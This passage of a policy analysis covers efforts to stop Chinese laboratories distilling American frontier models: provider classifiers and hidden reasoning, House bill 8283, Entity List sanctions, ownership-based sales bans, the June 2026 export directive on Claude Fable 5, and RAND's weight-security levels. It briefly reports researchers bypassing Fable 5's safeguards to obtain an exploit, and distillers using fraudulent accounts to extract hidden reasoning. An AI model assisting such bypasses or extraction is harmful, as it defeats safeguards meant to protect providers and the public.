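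Google changed its API after the researchers who tested Kimi K3 reported a weakness in how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic protected hidden reasoning. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that the three companies are also working together against distillation. Cooperation matters because a rival that one provider blocks can train on another's outputs. Anthropic says that no company can solve the problem alone and wants the cloud platforms that host its models to take part. OpenAI said in September that it still had to bring partner-hosted versions of its models up to the same standard as the versions it hosts itself.

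### Costs to honest customers

Anthropic says its classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that is the share of legitimate requests it stops, the classifier could wrongly block up to 10,000 in every ten million. The errors probably fall more often on people who ask a model to set out its reasoning in detail, perhaps to check a calculation, because they look more like distillers than someone who wants a recipe does.

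Hiding a model's reasoning affects every customer. In 2024 OpenAI warned users that they could lose access for probing its model's reasoning, and the developer Simon Willison complained that hiding how the model had handled a complex prompt was "a big step backwards". Researchers who test models for safety have the same difficulty. Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers most often used those routes to set up false accounts.

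These measures also cost the providers business. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Lambert points out that a company could go further and offer its best model only inside its own products, but he doesn't expect a leading laboratory to give up its API soon. He thinks stopping distillation completely is close to impossible while anyone can buy a model's outputs.

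### Whether hidden reasoning is the right thing to protect

These defences mainly protect a model's reasoning, so their effect on the delay depends on how much a student model loses without it. OpenAI tried to measure this in an internal study by training two versions of the same pretrained student on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive security. One version was trained with the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other with only what an ordinary user sees, namely the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use.

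After the first round of training, the student that saw the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only when both students could use the largest amount of computing power tested. With less, the other student did better. OpenAI still concluded that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking skills. The result seems to support a weaker claim, that the advantage of seeing the reasoning can shrink or reverse with further training.

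Researchers have also tried changing the outputs, for example by rewording them, adding misleading data, or leaving out the reasoning. One experiment compared nine such defences, using a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family as the teacher and a smaller one as the student. Rewording barely affected how much the student learned. Misleading data mostly made it worse at conversation. Removing the reasoning cut the student's score on a mathematics test from 67.8% to 31.4% but didn't hurt its coding.

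The experiment used closely related models and a distiller who made no effort to adapt, so the results may not hold for frontier models. They still suggest a gap in the defences. Hiding reasoning may protect mathematics well but do much less for the skills that followers want most, such as coding, which was among the main targets of the campaigns that Anthropic described.

### How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation

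Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In November, a joint investigation by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party went a little further, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction. The committees consulted frontier developers and received classified briefings, so their finding isn't fully independent of the developers' view. The Brookings Institution, as relayed by Just Security, says more cautiously that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories get close to the American frontier with far less computing power.

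By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Kimi K2.5 trailed GPT-5 by about 22 months less than its computing power alone would suggest. This is the best reason to think that followers have some kind of help, but the difference also reflects published research, Moonshot's own improvements in method, and errors in the estimates. Distillation could account for most of it or very little.

Lambert thinks distillation contributes less to Chinese laboratories' progress than the closed-model laboratories say. He accepts that it can bring very large gains in an area where a laboratory has no training process of its own, and help it catch up much faster there. He doesn't think distillation is crucial to the Chinese laboratories' abilities overall, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

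He gives two main reasons, besides the small scale of what DeepSeek was accused of in February. The first is that using another model's outputs well is a research problem, and researchers have often seen such data make the model trained on it worse. The second is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace them. He adds that the Chinese laboratories' published work shows they are very good at this kind of training.

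Lambert's argument from scale has weakened since he made it. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but Anthropic now attributes 80 times as many to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. The argument from reinforcement learning is stronger, though a teacher model can still write the practice tasks and grade the attempts. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude as a live grader during training, because DeepSeek had spread its requests over so many accounts.

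Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting flaws in Chrome, despite its high general rankings, is also some evidence that Moonshot relied on distillation. Closed models refuse to write attacks, so a model trained on their outputs has few to copy. Moonshot could also have spent less effort on hacking, which would produce the same weakness. GLM-5.3's success at similar tasks two months later shows that followers can close this gap quickly, with or without training on a closed model's outputs.

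A developer could narrow the dispute by training two copies of one model with the same computing power, one with a closed model's outputs and one without, and comparing them on private tests. If the best closed models gained a point a month on some scale and the distilled data added two points, distillation would be worth about two months of progress. OpenAI's study doesn't measure this, because both of its student models learned from the teacher. The accused laboratories could also settle much of the argument by publishing how much of their training data came from closed models and at which stage they used it, though they have little reason to.

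The new defences may provide a rougher test of distillation's effect. If Anthropic and OpenAI have cut extraction by 90% or more, and distillation matters as much as they say, Chinese models trained from late 2026 onwards should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came too soon to count, since Moonshot probably gathered most of its training data before the defences took full effect. Even a longer lag in 2027 would be hard to attribute to the defences if chip shortages got worse at the same time.

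## Laws and sanctions against unauthorised distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI can ban accounts and hide their models' reasoning, but they can't fine a Chinese competitor or cut off its supply of chips. Since April 2026, American officials and legislators have proposed several ways for the government to help. A law lengthens the delay only if it deprives a competitor of something it needs, such as accounts or computing power, or penalises distillation heavily enough that the competitor gives it up.

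### Why existing law fits badly

Breach of contract is the clearest legal claim against unauthorised distillers, but an American provider that won damages would struggle to collect them from a laboratory in Beijing.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) examines the other possible claims. Copyright doesn't help, because distillation copies no software code and an AI system can't be an author under American law. Patent law doesn't help either, because distilling a model doesn't in itself copy a patented method.

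A trade-secret claim requires the owner to have made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary outputs. The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass scraping of online insurance quotes. The defendant had allegedly taken enough of the database behind the quotes to threaten the plaintiff's business. Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling would apply to distillation, because the case also involved alleged copying of code. He wrote in July that a trade-secret claim would be stronger if distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they had. The September accusations against operators linked to Alibaba and Moonshot concern attempts to extract this reasoning, so such a claim may now be more plausible.

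The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it as covering people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not people who use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Breaking a provider's terms therefore does not generally violate it. A laboratory that returns under false names after a ban is in a weaker position. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to extract protected records from a public website. Sokhansanj considers this the most promising legal route.

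Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce under any statute. Most of the proposals therefore rely on what the US government can control, such as what American companies sell and whom they do business with.

### The April memorandum and the July line

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with AI companies about distillers and their tactics, helping the companies coordinate, and developing best practices with them. These steps could slow a follower by helping providers block it. The administration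 also promises to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but does not commit to any specific measure. On 24 April, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build it (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture (VOA, 2026, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*).

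Kratsios defended open models the same week. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes him as writing that legitimate distillation into smaller models "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that large-scale covert distillation to steal American technology is unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that engaged in such covert distillation.

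The administration thus objects to how a developer gets a capability, not to publishing weights that have it, so its position does little to prevent misuse.

### House bill 8283

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced House bill 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April. It would give the State Department 180 days after enactment to identify foreign organisations that had extracted capabilities from American closed models, and those that had supplied the fraudulent accounts. The department would publish the extractors' names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Within 210 days, a committee of government agencies would have to vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List. The President could also choose to freeze their American assets and forbid Americans to deal with them.

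Just Security defends this discretion, arguing that the threat of sanctions gives the President bargaining power only while he can still choose not to impose them. He can already impose such sanctions under emergency powers, so the bill would mainly add a regular process and a public record. That record could be valuable because Just Security expects it to include findings on the role distillation plays in each laboratory's work, which nobody outside the laboratories can now establish.

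The bill weakens its compulsory vote by covering only attacks that take place after the State Department finishes its first assessment, which could be just 30 days before the voting deadline. The campaigns of 2026 would not trigger a vote, although the President could impose sanctions for them. This gives laboratories a reason to stop, but a laboratory that had already collected the data it wanted would lose little by stopping.

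The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved House bill 8283, with amendments, by 43 votes to 0 in April (The Lobby News, *H.R. 8283*). In June, Huizenga offered it as an addition to a larger bill, in a version that puts the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The bill seems to have gone no further. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) names four chip bills whose provisions legislators hoped to attach to the annual defence bill, and House bill 8283 is not one of them. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. The unanimous committee vote suggests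 that someone could revive it.

### Whom the bill would catch

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another model, if the extractor does any one of three things:

- gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

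Officials could infer the purpose from evidence such as the volume and timing of the requests or the coordinated use of many accounts.

Critics object mainly to the third condition, because it would let a breach of a company's terms count as an attack even if nobody had lied about their identity. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports action against large-scale extraction but wants Congress to narrow the bill so it doesn't discourage legitimate research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report, sets out similar objections in more detail. Terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. The critics want the bill to require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each listed organisation, and explicit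 protection for open-source and safety research.

The bill partly meets these objections. It exempts training that follows the provider's terms or has the provider's permission, and it applies only to foreign people and organisations, so an American academic could not be listed. But the exemption lets each provider decide what is lawful. The bill also reaches beyond China and Russia, because any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack counts as an "entity of concern". A Canadian student who broke a provider's terms by training a small model on a few thousand of its closed model's answers would meet the definition. Officials would probably ignore the student, but a university's lawyers might not want to rely on that.

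Narrowing the definition would probably have little downside. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February ran through fraudulent accounts, so a test based on fraud would still have covered them. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants the government to punish industrial-scale fraud and leave distillation itself alone. He thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable.

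### The Entity List and sanctions

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled American items without a licence. Just Security's essay on imposing costs proposes adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with a presumption that the department would refuse licences. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* also asks the government to consider listing companies that conduct distillation attacks. The legal standard for listing is fairly low, since officials need only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that an organisation is acting against American national security or foreign policy interests.

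The US administration has so far held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, although a panel of government agencies had approved the listings by June, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The Commerce Department did add seven Southeast Asian companies to the blacklist on 23 November, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. It cited the risk that they would divert advanced chips and did not accuse them of distillation. Alibaba denied that the subsidiary had ever diverted restricted chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

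Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, so its record gives some idea of what listing achieves. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's joint November report, the chairmen point out that GLM-5.3 came from a listed company. Listing may have slowed Zhipu, but it did not stop the company from catching up or, if Anthropic is right, deter it from distilling Claude.

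This isn't very surprising, because distillers work through false accounts, which they can still use after being listed. Listing can lengthen catch-up time mainly by reducing the number of chips a laboratory can buy. But Just Security concedes that a listed company can still use foreign data centres or rent American computing power through intermediaries. Some listed firms have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. Washington wrote a rule to cover majority-owned subsidiaries automatically, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

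Just Security therefore proposes listing only as a first step. An executive order would then bar American cloud companies from providing training compute to listed laboratories and freeze the assets of executives, engineers and account resellers involved in the campaigns. If the laboratories still did not stop, the government would block all dealings with them. IAPS also wants the government to consider sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which can apply to people who give significant support to trade-secret theft. The sanctions might cover the resellers, but only if model outputs count as trade secrets, which Sokhansanj doubts.

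Sanctions on resellers have the best chance of slowing distillation itself, since one reseller's network ran about 20,000 accounts, most of the accounts that Anthropic described in February. Full sanctions on the laboratories would be much more disruptive. They could create legal trouble for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and China might retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths.

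### Helping providers to block extraction

Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October to help providers defend themselves. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by China, Russia and a few other countries. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers. House bill 8283 instead uses companies' terms of service to make that distinction.

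Harrigan told Johnson that China may be choosing to stay six to twelve months behind, spending 5 to 10% as much as American companies, until it is ready to overtake them. If he is right, stopping distillation might push Chinese laboratories to invest more in their own research, and the extra delay would shrink over time.

The bill went to the House science committee and will also lapse in January unless Congress passes it. It sets a deadline for publishing the standards once they exist but none for developing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Standards could still slow a follower if the weaker providers adopted them. IAPS, which also proposes a NIST framework, expects it to help mainly smaller model developers, cloud platforms and API resellers that lack the expertise to defend themselves.

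Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, may also deter providers from working together against distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Bloomberg reported in April that they were unsure how much the law allowed. According to Just Security, courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of details about fraudulent accounts and attackers' methods. But each exchange would need its own legal analysis, and cautious company lawyers would slow the sharing.

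The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a joint statement that such exchanges are lawful. The agencies issued one for cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the following year. The institute wants Congress to do the same here. Sokhansanj also favours a targeted antitrust exemption, while the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would offer one in exchange for open releases. House bill 8283 would let companies report attacks confidentially to the Commerce Department, but would not exempt them from antitrust law when they share information with each other.

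An antitrust exemption that let AI companies warn each other about distillers could slow a developer trying to catch up, at little public expense. Resellers replace banned accounts within hours, so one provider's warning is most useful to the others if it arrives immediately. The exemption would have to be worded narrowly, because companies that can jointly decide who counts as a distiller could also shut out legitimate competitors.

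The House committees' report includes both approaches, with some recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defences and others on penalising illicit extraction. The recommendations have no legal force, and the Republican chairmen who presented them will lose their chairmanships in January.

### Signs of an effect

The first reports that a crackdown has slowed Chinese laboratories concern the providers' own safeguards. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report of 26 November, cites an unnamed source who said safeguards against distillation were part of the reason Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5. The report says they also slowed Moonshot. Anonymous sources close to a company may prefer to blame American restrictions for its engineering problems. Zhipu also released GLM-5.4 that week,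 and says a new design lets the model match others about three to four times its size. The capability gap may therefore have grown less than the missed target suggests.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would probably affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than limits on computing power. Distilled data is most useful in post-training, which developers use to refine a model for particular tasks and to produce the smaller releases between flagships. Limits on computing power affect the large training runs behind the flagships. If he is right, standards and information sharing could lengthen the delay within months, whereas Entity List designation would take longer to work and would depend on how well the government enforced its chip controls.

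## Refusing model access to firms controlled by rival states

Account bans and sanctions come after somebody has caught a distiller, but a provider can act earlier by refusing to sell to certain customers. The simplest way is to refuse whole countries, as OpenAI did with China in 2024. That block was incomplete from the start. According to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to customers in Hong Kong through its cloud service, Azure. Meanwhile, Alibaba and Zhipu offered developers tens of millions of free tokens on their own models.

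A country block also doesn't stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Germany, which has a local address and bank account. Under an ownership rule, the provider refuses the subsidiary because a Chinese company controls it.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic adopted such a rule on 4 September 2025. Its terms already barred use in China and other unsupported regions, but companies from those regions kept getting access through foreign subsidiaries, according to *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new rule excludes any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

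The Decoder cited the Financial Times as saying that Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anthropic gave two reasons. First, Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so a subsidiary's work with Claude could end up serving the army. Second, a customer could distil Claude to improve its own models and compete with American firms.

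Only the second aim has much to do with the delay. Refusing a Chinese-owned shipping company in Rotterdam doesn't lengthen it, because the company isn't going to train a frontier model. The few laboratories that could use Claude's outputs to catch up are known by name, and a provider could refuse only them and their affiliates. But the broader rule makes it harder for a laboratory to hide among ordinary Chinese-owned customers.

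For the first aim, refusal helps only until an open-weight model can do the same work, since the refused customer can then download that model. Based on recent estimates of the delay, refusing a customer today's best model denies it that level of ability for perhaps four to eight months.

### What OpenAI, Google and the clouds do

OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times in July 2026 that they supplied AI to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military, but the list doesn't forbid such sales.

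OpenAI does not allow direct access from inside China. It lets certain Chinese-owned companies use its models in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. Google relies on terms that forbid distillation and concedes that sophisticated users can get around geographical limits. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, wants to keep the most advanced models from companies based in China, wherever they connect from.

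Alibaba's case allows a rough comparison between refusing such firms and selling to them openly. Anthropic had refused Alibaba's subsidiaries since September 2025, but in June 2026 it told Congress that it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and held over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI, which sold openly to an Alibaba subsidiary, suspended API access for Alibaba-affiliated users the same month because it suspected distillation. If both companies are right, neither approach stopped the attempts, and Anthropic's rule pushed Alibaba into using false accounts, which are more trouble to run but harder to trace. OpenAI could at least identify the users it cut off. Neither company has published enough to show which approach let more data through.

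Anthropic also applies its rule to customers who use Claude through other companies' clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Google's cloud sells both Gemini and Claude, so Google may sell Gemini to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary while Anthropic's rule excludes the same customer from Claude.

### What a provider has to check

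An ownership rule requires four kinds of check, and each has gaps.

To refuse these firms, a provider first has to know who its customers are. It can ask a company for registration documents and a contract, but it can't reasonably demand the same from every individual subscriber. A distiller that spreads its work over thousands of small accounts can look like many individual subscribers. Alibaba's alleged accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, too few to make any one of them conspicuous.

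Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Berlin. Multiplying the shares gives 36%, which is under Anthropic's ownership threshold, although the Shenzhen company can outvote everyone else at both levels. Anthropic's broader wording about control would cover the Berlin firm, but someone has to notice the chain of ownership and judge that it amounts to control. Some company registers don't list shareholders, and a firm can change hands after it signs up. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how the company checks ownership.

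Resellers are a third gap. A cloud company that resells a model contracts directly with the customer and knows things about that customer that the developer doesn't, so it has to apply the developer's rule as carefully as the developer would, even where its own rules are looser. Unofficial resellers, which Anthropic blames for much of the distillation traffic, have no reason to apply the rule.

Monitoring how customers use the model can catch some of the barred firms that gain access anyway. It works better against copying the model than against misuse, because bulk extraction leaves a pattern of repeated prompts across many accounts. A request to translate a manual or plan deliveries looks the same whether it comes from a retailer or an army supplier.

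Anthropic has acknowledged that the rule is hard to enforce, and in early July 2026 it announced further measures against Chinese firms' workarounds, Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US government tried a much wider refusal that summer. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders.

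On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The restriction applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Citizens and lawful permanent residents were exempt. The department threatened criminal penalties in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

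Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. The order covered far more people than an ownership rule does:

| Basis for refusal | What the provider must know | Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore | French company in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place (OpenAI, 2024) | Where the customer is | Can buy | Can buy |
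| Ownership (Anthropic, 2025) | Who controls the customer | Cannot buy | Can buy |
| Nationality (Commerce Department, 2026) | Each user's citizenship or residence status | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

The US government and Anthropic disagree about the reasons for the directive to suspend access to Fable 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks described this as making a cyber weapon work and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and the flaws minor.

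Anthropic then tested other models. Several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests on its own disputed product, but its claim is specific and others could check it.

The government may have had another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report had a single source, and Anthropic says that officials never raised the matter. If the report is true, the government was worried about copying as well as misuse, and an order aimed at that group would have been a better fit than one covering every foreigner.

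Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. He also confirmed that no other agencies had reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The government reversed itself in two steps. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June it let a list of approved organisations, together with their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future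 models for testing.

The approved list solved the sorting problem because Anthropic needed only to recognise the organisations on it, and did not have to establish anything about everyone else. This works for a model meant for a few hundred defenders, but not for one with hundreds of millions of users.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order depended on a legal claim that no one had made before about an AI model. Under American export rules, an export usually means sending an item out of the country. "Releasing" controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States also counts, and lawyers call this a deemed export. But someone who sends a prompt to Claude receives only its answer, not the model.

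The rules might apply to a hosted model in three ways. The first is to control the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the most straightforward fit. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so this would affect only the employees who handle them.

The second approach is to control particular answers. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled, so a sufficiently dangerous answer could itself be an export. This would support a demand for better filters, but it is a weak basis for cutting off people who use the model for ordinary work, such as a French accountant.

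The third approach is to treat access as the export, as the June order seems to have done. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two obstacles. The export control bureau has classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The department could reply that distillation lets a user extract the model's abilities, so access amounts to release. But the rules exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can recover the source code from it with much work.

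This seems a good answer based on the text of the law. But distillation is a more serious leak than the comparison suggests, given the scale of the campaigns Anthropic alleges. That is a reason to pass a new law more than to stretch the reading of the old one. The House seems to have thought the existing law fell short, since in January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology.

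The order was also weak because the department relied on a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, to restrict people from everywhere. In a letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked for the factual basis and whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same capability.

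A company sued on 23 June, and a week later the government lifted the order. The legal question remained unsettled, and Kessler has told Congress that his bureau still has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. An order that refused only named Chinese laboratories and their subsidiaries would raise the same legal question about access, but it would at least match the countries in the rule the department cited.

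### Did it slow anyone down?

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, and advertised borderless access. The weights seem to have followed on 16 June. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the release a response to the order and "no coincidence" in substance, but gives no evidence from inside the company. Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, so at most the order changed the release date and the advertising.

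GLM-5.2 finished training before the order, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so GLM-5.2 can't show whether refusing access slows followers.

The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, which reached users on 16 July. Fable 5 was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days to collect its outputs before K3's launch. Between those periods nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, which is a stricter refusal than any ownership rule. If the accusation is correct, a shutdown of nearly three weeks didn't prevent the copying. If it is wrong, K3 got close to the frontier without Fable's help. Neither possibility suggests that refusing access would work well, though a year-long shutdown might have had a different result.

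The ownership rule has been in place longer, but its effect is no easier to see. Epoch AI's average lag for open models was about a month longer in early 2026 than in earlier years, as Anthropic would hope, while AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber ability shrank over roughly the same time. The effect of one company's refusal would probably be too small to show up in either figure, since a laboratory Anthropic turned away could still buy access from OpenAI or Google.

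### What refusal costs

The most obvious cost to a provider that is the only one to refuse these firms is lost revenue, some of which goes to competitors. Anthropic accepted that cost in 2025 when it adopted such a rule. If OpenAI and Google adopted the same rule, Anthropic would no longer lose these customers to them.

The June order also hurt the people it was meant to protect. Losing Mythos 5 weakened allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). American organisations got it back first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that prompted it. Graylin and Rosenwasser claim that such a ban locks out most of the laboratories' engineers, but their figure, that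 up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born, includes citizens and permanent residents, whom the order exempted.

Refusal may also push customers towards models that nobody can switch off. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a new model as free from the risk of export controls. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, reported that many more American businesses were talking about open models, the most capable of which are Chinese. Talk and advertising are weak evidence of a lasting shift. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But that share had been growing since late 2024, long before the order.

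If customers move, the delay could shrink, because Chinese laboratories would earn more from hosting their models and have more reason to publish the next one. An ownership rule is less likely to cause this than a ban by nationality. A German manufacturer is unlikely to lose access under Anthropic's rule unless a Chinese company buys it, whereas in June it lost access overnight through no fault of its own.

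## Protecting model weights from theft

Account bans, hidden reasoning and ownership rules no longer restrict someone who has copied a closed model's weights from servers controlled by its developer or a cloud partner.

### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself at once, whereas a distiller has to collect the model's answers and train another model on them. RAND, an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the thief would then need only computing power to run the model and its architecture (the design that determines how the weights fit together), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, so a thief could generate about 16 trillion tokens for the price of the training.

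Theft also removes any safeguard that isn't part of the weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of Anthropic's report, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

But stolen weights don't show how to build the next model, so a thief that catches up with the victim by stealing them will start to fall behind again unless it can improve the model itself. The methods behind a model are a separate target and harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some can be passed on in a brief conversation. A follower that learned a laboratory's methods could train its own models sooner, however well the laboratory guarded its weights.

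### RAND's five levels

Most debate about weight security uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might get at weights. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker each should withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Typical additions | Independent layers of defence |
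|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, through interfaces that make copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware | 4 |
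| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network | 8 |

RAND wrote that no one could reach SL5 at the time and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

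RAND left companies and governments to decide which level on the scale a particular model needs, since that depends on how dangerous the model is.

### Where the laboratories say they stand

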